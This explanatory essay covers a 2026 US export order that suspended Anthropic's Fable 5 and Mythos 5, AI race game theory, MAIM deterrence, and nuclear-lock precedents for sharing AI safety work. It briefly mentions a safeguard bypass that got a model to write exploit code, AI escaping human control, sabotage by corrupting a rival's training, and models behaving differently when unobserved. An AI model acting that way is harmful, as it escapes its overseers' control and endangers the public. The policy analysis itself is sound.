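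Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Since it could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, it switched both models off for everyone.

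The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

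Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, before and after the company improved them.

The department's legal grounds were unusual. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters for computer chips bound for China. The ban covered all foreigners, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

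The order also treated remote use of the model as an export. Anthropic's customers send text to the model over the internet and get text back, without receiving a copy of it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that such remote use of software was not an export. A commentary in Lawfare nonetheless described the order's legal basis as at least plausible on its face, and more plausible than the basis for the government's attempt earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

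Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that that earlier dispute led some observers to suspect the government was singling Anthropic out. When Anthropic announced the ban, the department had published neither the letter nor its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Without the reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the government knew of a danger that Anthropic had missed.

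### How access returned

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that there were more than 100, but it was unclear which ones or how the government had chosen them. The permission also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic.

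OpenAI announced a similar arrangement the same day. At the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default". The request weakens the suspicion that only Anthropic was under pressure, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

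The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though not to all the same users.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of trusted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations |

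In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also offered the government earlier access to new models and computing power for research. A new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which hinders people who write and repair software.

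The department could reimpose the controls. In its letter of 30 June, it "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reevaluation and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

### Allies without an exemption

The United States made no exception for its closest allies. The British government spent a weekend lobbying the White House to restore access, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 country would be "completely illogical", in a story reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*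 (2026).

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials suggested they were more likely to lift the ban for the whole world than for Britain alone. That makes some sense if they were worried about a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, because the hole would exist whoever used the model. But the same reasoning would apply to American users, and the order did not cover them.

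Foreign cyber defenders lost access too, though how many is uncertain. The Next Web (2026) reported that the ban cut off European governments, companies and research institutions in Glasswing, and named NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among them. ENISA had been offered access but seems not to have started using the model, since before the ban it was still discussing how to make access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Anthropic said its older models were unaffected, so some foreign partners may have kept the version of Mythos they received before June.

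The allies drew different lessons. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against "over-reliance on certain models" and called on countries to diversify, though he did not blame anyone. French leaders wanted faster support for Mistral, a French AI company. At the G7 summit in Evian, several governments proposed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allied countries or companies access to the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*.

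Some European politicians and commentators called the ban a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis rejects that interpretation in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the incident was not a deliberate move against any ally. The facts mostly support him, since the order applied to all foreigners and Americans lost access as well. But a hospital that depends on a foreign model is harmed by losing access whether or not the foreign government meant to target its country.

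The ban showed how quickly Washington could withdraw American AI, in the same year that it was asking other countries to adopt it. For assurance, states therefore need both tests they trust and some confidence that a foreign system will still be available next month, which no safety test can give them.

### Whether withholding a model protects anyone

The government did not explain its reasons publicly, but there is a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so a spy or criminal who got past its safeguards might gain some of that ability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that perfect safeguards are probably impossible today and that someone will probably find a way around many of them at once.

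Attackers also move faster than defenders, because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders must write a patch and wait for thousands of organisations to install it. If trusted defenders get a new model first, they can repair the worst flaws before attackers have anything as good. The executive order's staged release follows this logic.

Defenders reply that delay leaves everyone exposed. Attackers already have other models, including open-weight ones that no export order can recall. Keeping a better tool from a foreign bank's security team does not stop attackers from using these models against the bank. The framework that followed the executive order does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

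Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, which only partly helps the defenders' case. If those models were as good for this kind of work, attackers gained little from the bypass, but defenders also lost little when Fable 5 went offline. The defenders have a stronger complaint about Mythos 5, which had no equal and which foreign partners waited longer to get back.

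Even there the damage is hard to judge. When an American team uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a common operating system, the patch also protects users in Kenya and France. Foreign defenders lose most on software that only they use, such as a national tax system or a hospital's own database, because no American team is likely to examine it. Repair is the bottleneck, so finding more flaws would have made people safer only if someone had time to fix them. No public estimate exists of how many flaws went unrepaired or how many attacks succeeded because of the ban.

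The argument for a head start is therefore convincing, but it does not justify restricting access by nationality. If defenders should get access first, so should the people who protect French power stations and British hospitals. Each extra partner gives spies another place to steal access, so the government had a reason to be selective. But it could have chosen partners by how well they protect their systems instead of by country. It had already relaxed the nationality rule a little on 26 June, when it restored access for the approved organisations' foreign employees.

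### What common standards could have changed

Joint testing alone did not win allies an exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, along with the American government and private groups, but British users still lost access. Washington was willing to rely on its own tests, and the settlement that brought the model back included an improved classifier tested by the American centre.

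Companies and governments had no common standard for deciding when a bypass was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, and having one might have helped more. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to discover.

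The Amazon technique shows why even this would leave room for dispute. It would probably score low on the first two measures, since other models could do the same things and Anthropic considered the bypass narrow. But Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it might score high for ease of use and discovery. Governments would have to agree on how to weight the measures. So far the companies are writing the standard, and it will settle few disputes between states unless governments adopt it.

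Security standards could also widen access. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell permitted users from forbidden ones. If it had already checked the identity and security of its most sensitive customers, it could have kept the approved ones connected, provided the government accepted those checks. ENISA's case suggests that such arrangements can work across borders but are slow to set up. According to Techzine, the agency obtained Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation, for defensive use only and without the newer Mythos 5.1.

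The European Union also has some power to demand access. Its AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI law in August, and a Commission spokesman had said beforehand that it would use them to obtain access to Mythos if needed, as reported in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. If Washington forbade the access that Brussels demanded, a developer would have to break one side's law or leave that side's market. An agreement between the US and the EU would avoid that choice.

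Before June 2026, AI was already helping defenders find thousands of flaws without any international agreement on AI safety. The American export order, issued on national security grounds, then took the newest models away from everyone and kept the best one from most foreign defenders for longer. Agreed standards were therefore not a precondition for AI to help with cyber defence, but without them allies had little with which to contest the decision.

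They still do not know what standard they would have to meet. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. In early November, The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about it. One of the unanswered questions Conner lists is whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing their models with foreign governments at all.

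## A race model of safety under rivalry

Supporters of export controls say that a country with a lead in AI can take the time to be careful, while critics say that rivalry tempts every country to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race in which both claims can be true. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

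### How the race works

Teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. The race is easiest to follow with two teams.

1. Each team has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means every precaution.
3. Safety costs speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level.
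4. The team with the higher score finishes first and wins.
5. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working safely and a 60% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds the rival winning. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an enmity above 1, but Armstrong and colleagues left enmities that high out of their model.

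### How safe the leader can afford to be

Suppose both teams know each other's capability and one leads by 0.2. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without making it worthwhile for the laggard to do so.

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, letting the leader win is worth an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the laggard. The laggard could instead win by choosing a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4. Because overtaking is worth more, the leader has to lower its safety level to stay in front. At a safety level of 0.4, letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the laggard, and overtaking is worth slightly less than 0.2. The laggard no longer gains by overtaking, so the leader doesn't have to lower its safety level further.

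The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, *d* its lead and *e* the enmity. The laggard gets *s*(1 − *e*) if the leader wins, and just under *s* − *d* if it overtakes. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d* / *e*.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for teams that know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later derived it as a special case of a more general model.

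| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The model is useful for showing which changes make a race safer, and why. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a country's enmity or its lead in AI on the model's scale.

### Why both camps can use the formula

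A larger lead makes the leader safer, as supporters of export controls say, and so does lower enmity, as supporters of cooperation say. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

One policy can change both the lead and enmity. Suppose export controls increase a lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but anger the other country, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

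Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the laggard's, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. A leader could therefore become safer by making its victory less threatening to the laggard, for instance by credibly promising to share the benefits. This resembles the bargain argument, in which states accept safety rules in return for a share of AI. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar exchange, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

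In the model, an agreement could also make both sides better off. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. If both agreed to take every precaution, the leader would still win, but the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard.

But the laggard could do better still by cheating. If it secretly reduced its safety level to just under 0.8, it would win and receive a payoff of almost 0.8. An agreement would therefore need a way for each side to verify that the other is keeping its promise. If enmity is 1, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's victory, however safe, so it has no reason to sign. Rivals may have to become less hostile before the laggard would benefit from a safety agreement.

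### What the teams know and how many compete

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more. The table uses their formulas for the highest enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
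| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When teams know everyone's capability, even a strong team takes large risks if it has a close rival, so sharing this knowledge can make disaster more likely. Whether it does depends on enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when each also knows the other's.

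Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and these vary widely. More competitors can then reduce the risk, since the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

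Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, because research involves luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race.

This changes the result about information. Unless the race is very decisive, it is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the result reversed only when a 0.2 advantage in the score gave about a 77% chance of winning. A state that knows it is hopelessly behind may stop racing, but if it has to guess, it may keep taking risks.

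The missile race of the 1950s is one of their examples. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first nuclear test, although some scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the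 atmosphere, which their calculations had suggested was very unlikely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. Secrecy also has a drawback that a model of a single race leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. When rivals are trying to reach an agreement, not knowing each other's capabilities may make them suspicious as well as cautious.

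### When a safer technology increases the risk

In the original model, making the technology safer always reduces the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows why this can fail when states choose whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If researchers make a dangerous system somewhat safer, a state that would have waited may decide to use it. Economists call this risk compensation; a driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely.

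Suppose an AI weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if used, and both rivals consider it too dangerous to use. A new safety method reduces the chance to 10%, and one of them deploys the weapon. The weapon is safer than before, but the chance of disaster has risen from 0% to 10%.

Safety research can still reduce the danger in Stafford and colleagues' model if states would use the technology anyway. Hostile rivals are more likely to do so because they are already willing to take large risks. Sharing a partial improvement is most likely to backfire between states that were still holding back, so researchers might do better to wait until they have a method that removes most of the risk. This is a reason to be careful about which safety techniques rivals share, especially those that also make AI more capable.

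Stafford and colleagues also qualify the claim that a larger lead is safer. A laggard with little chance of winning may give up, and a laggard that is only moderately hostile may wait until it catches up. But a laggard that is both capable and very hostile may use a technology it barely understands, because waiting means losing. If it caught up, it could match its rival using methods it understood better. With such a laggard, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

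*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The result shows only that the temptation to develop unsafely is real, because a government has advisers and far more to lose than a player in an experiment.

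### The case for staying ahead

The American government adopted the language of a race in its 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's aims to achieve "global AI dominance" and remove regulatory barriers. Amodei's "entente", the alliance of democracies described earlier, would also keep its members ahead.

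Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a safety case for seeking a lead in 2024. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the extra time on safety. It could then organise an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race formula supports the first part of this argument, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing.

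Amodei adds a reason to hurry. He writes that AI can help build smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (essay quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). If he is right, a democracy that falls behind for a year might never catch up.

Rendall and colleagues object that a leader with time to work on safety might use it to get further ahead instead. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would pursue the goals its makers intended. The administration's export order of June 2026 responded to the risk of hacking, not loss of control.

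They also doubt that China would wait while the United States built something that could dominate it. China might attack first, or start racing in earnest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains the logic supporters of racing rely on. If each country does better by racing whatever the other does, both will race, even if both would prefer to go slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the other side more likely to race and adds dangers for the racer too, so it may not be in a country's own interest.

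This reply is stronger if China is not already racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is rushing towards superintelligence, but they rely on what it says and does in public, which might not reveal a secret project. Their argument that a lead would not calm a rival is stronger. A rival only months behind is capable enough to take dangerous risks instead of giving up. A policy that keeps it just behind and makes it more hostile could produce the situation that Stafford and colleagues consider most dangerous.

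### The case for deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue against trying to win the AI race outright. They expect that if one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, because the system would either escape control and endanger everyone or give that country power over the rest. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

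Sabotage could escalate in stages. A country might begin by spying on its rival's AI developers, then secretly corrupt the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also argue that burying a large data centre to protect it would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

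In the simple race model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer, but under MAIM a large lead invites an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American project to monopolise superintelligence for this reason, as China would notice it before it succeeded. They also think a voluntary pause would fail because militaries want the dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

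Hendrycks and Khoja quote critics at RAND who found a weak point in this theory. A country loses its project whether it halts to avoid sabotage or continues and is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that attacks can expect to lose far more than its missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could still slow a determined country. The country would also have to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. But much of this depends on the sabotage working, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing would be more reliable, but both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

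Timing is another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI systems without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. Neither estimate is based on experience of a full recursion, and a country planning its defence would have to allow for the shorter one.

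Sabotage could also damage AI that helps with shared problems, for example if a data centre training a dangerous model also ran a hospital's software. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain in advance what would provoke an attack, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. The US and Chinese governments would have to agree on much of this in direct talks, so even a strategy based on threats needs some cooperation to keep a mistake from starting a war.

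### Whether safety always costs speed

The race formula assumes that precautions slow a team down, and many do. Testing takes time, and Fable 5's stricter classifier made the model less useful to programmers.

But a reckless developer can also lose customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a product is unsafe and refuse to use it. Suppose an unsafe developer works twice as fast as a safe rival. It would get two thirds of the market, compared with half if both were safe. If the chance of discovery is more than one in four, its expected share falls below the half it would get by being safe.

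Anthropic lost all of Fable 5's customers for almost three weeks because of the export order. The case shows that a safety problem can delay a company far longer than another round of testing would. It does not show that customers or governments reliably punish the least careful developer, because the model already had strong safeguards. Independent tests could make safety problems easier to find before release.

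Some safety work also makes a product better, so companies have a reason to do it even in a race. A hospital, for example, has more use for a model that follows instructions reliably. Rivalry is more likely to make companies skip precautions that customers cannot see, such as delaying a release to check whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

### Whether one winner takes everything

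Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to build a very powerful AI gets all the benefits. Most uses of AI today do not work like this. A country with the second-best weather model, for example, still gets useful storm warnings. When rivals can share a market, each loses less by finishing second and so has less reason to take a large risk to finish first.

Superintelligence might be different, because a lead of a few months could become enormous. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a country could do a decade of AI development in a year.

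Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap would widen once one country automated its research. Spies might still steal the improvements, as some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect. Nobody knows how large or lasting the advantage would be, but governments may race if they merely believe it would be decisive.

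Even if a race has only one winner, a losing team can cause a disaster while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too. Each team then gets less protection from its own care, so it has less reason to be careful. This strengthens the spillover argument, because a leader cannot make the world safe through its own care alone.

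That danger comes mostly from frontier models, so it gives governments a reason to seek agreement on those models rather than on every use of AI.

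## Sharing safety techniques with a rival, from nuclear locks to AI research

A country racing a rival to develop a technology can still have good reason to make the rival's version safer, because an accident on either side could harm both. For this reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, in the early 1960s. Two decades later it refused China the same help. Researchers have used both decisions to work out which AI safety techniques rivals could share.

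### Why the United States could share its locks

A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so neither a thief nor an officer acting without orders can set it off. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have such locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

The United States also gave up very little by sharing the locks. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. An engineer who knows that a bomb should need a code can design a lock for her own country's bomb without seeing anyone else's. Safer Soviet weapons were in the United States' interest even if it got nothing in return, so it did not need a safety treaty first.

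### China's request and the laboratory exchange

China asked for the same technology, permissive action links, in 1982. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request home from a trip on which he became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew considered the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument was also debatable, since the treaty bans helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

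Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried again in the 1990s. In 1994 he and his colleagues told the department that China relied on careful handling rather than design to keep its warheads safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the conventional explosive could cause a significant nuclear explosion.

Chinese scientists were interested in working on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended it as one of four areas for cooperation. The State Department instead restricted the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. Many in Washington feared espionage and suspected China of helping the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. China was also improving its own arsenal. In October 1994, the same week Hecker's team visited the Chinese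 weapons laboratory, China tested a device that later helped it build missiles with several warheads.

Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 American and Chinese specialists demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear materials at an institute in Beijing. Then a U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March 1999 the New York Times reported that the FBI suspected a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, but by then the laboratory exchange had collapsed.

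Hecker helped create the exchange and has an interest in defending it. Still, cooperation on civilian nuclear security had visible results. Five Chinese specialists who trained at American laboratories between 1984 and 1994 became the core of China's system for tracking nuclear material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes further work on nuclear terrorism between Stanford University and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

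American cooperation with Russia was closer. After the Soviet Union dissolved, the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together directly to secure Russian warheads and nuclear materials during years of political and economic turmoil. Most of that work ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

### Complexity and trust

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the two conditions Ding identified, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides.

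If a safety technique is simple, one country can explain the idea and the other can build its own version. If it is complex, experts from both countries have to work together closely, and each side may learn secrets about the other's weapons. Rivals will accept that risk only if they trust each other a good deal.

Sharing the early locks required little trust because they were simple. One-point safety depends on the design of the warhead, so American experts could hardly have helped China achieve it without discussing warhead designs, which the Cox committee accused China of stealing.

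American officials could have described an early lock to China as easily as they had to the Soviet Union, so complexity does not fully explain the refusal of 1982. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) emphasises that American and Soviet experts already had a history of engagement, while the lack of one impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. RAND therefore suggests that American and Chinese AI experts get to know each other now, in case their governments need to cooperate later.

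A handful of nuclear cases cannot establish a general rule, and Hatz lists several differences that critics see between AI and nuclear technology: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, and AI systems are harder to detect than nuclear weapons. Ding's distinction, however, does not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Two governments could agree on a definition of a serious AI accident by exchanging documents, much as the United States could explain an early nuclear lock. But their experts could not jointly test whether a model can help design a pathogen without discussing what makes a pathogen dangerous.

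### Four risks of working with a rival

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues examined such differences. The 22 researchers, from universities and institutes including Oxford, RAND and Mila in Montreal, identified four risks for a country that cooperates with a rival on AI safety research.

1. **Advancing capabilities worldwide.** Safety research can make AI more powerful as well as safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. This can make a model both less harmful and more useful.
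2. **Helping the rival more.** A leading country may lose part of its advantage if the rival learns more from the work than it does.
3. **Exposing secrets.** To estimate how badly AI could damage a country's power grid, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
4. **Giving openings for sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that both countries will use.

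They then rated each risk for four areas of research in which governments or experts had already begun or proposed cooperation.

| Area | Advancing capabilities worldwide | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
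| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

### From verification to joint evaluations

Verification means checking that another party's claims about its AI systems or computing are true. If a country says how much computing power it used to train a model, others can learn a method for confirming the figure without learning how to build a better model. The parties can also agree beforehand on what an inspector may learn. For example, the Open Skies Treaty lets member states fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

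An inspector in a data centre might still notice how the owner protects it, and a rival that helped design the checking equipment could give itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. But technical precautions cannot keep a government in an agreement. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

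Protocols are written procedures and standards. For example, countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, so that a report from one makes sense in another. Protocols mostly record what all parties already know, and writing one doesn't require anyone to hand over a model or a computer. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

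Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. One proposal is for several countries to fund and share a computing cluster. A partner could tamper with the machines or use them to develop a harmful system, although the others would be more likely to notice than if that country worked alone. Sharing software can be much less risky. Inspect, a British toolkit for testing AI models, reveals no secrets about any country's existing computers, and allied institutes have already used it in joint tests.

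Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testers try to get a model's best performance so that they do not underestimate it, and their methods can also make the model more capable. For instance, researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later included that instruction in their products. Tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons also require sensitive expertise. Rivals could more easily work together on tests for false or biased answers.

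When rivals cooperate on verification and protocols, they can largely decide in advance what to reveal. This is harder with infrastructure and evaluations, which may give a partner access to computers, models or expertise that it could use for other purposes. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation in these last two areas is more challenging, not that rivals should avoid it.

The risk ratings are expert judgements, not experimental results, and Bucknall and colleagues did not measure the benefits of cooperation in any area. A government would need to know both the risks and the benefits. Protocols are low-risk because they record knowledge both sides already have, but this also means each side may learn very little from them. A joint test for dangerous biological abilities would be riskier but might prevent much more harm.

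The low ratings are also weak evidence about AI safety research as a whole. The four areas leave out most methods for training models to behave safely, such as RLHF, where safety and capability are often hard to separate.

### Joint research by Americans and Chinese

Researchers began working together before governments had settled these questions. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. But American researchers still write a large majority of their AI safety papers without foreign co-authors.

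Co-authorship shows that this research can continue without an agreement between governments, but not who gains from it. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, is an example from outside safety research. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI around the world. The laboratory's first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Microsoft, its Chinese competitors and the rest of the field all gained, so a security official and a scientist might judge the laboratory very differently.

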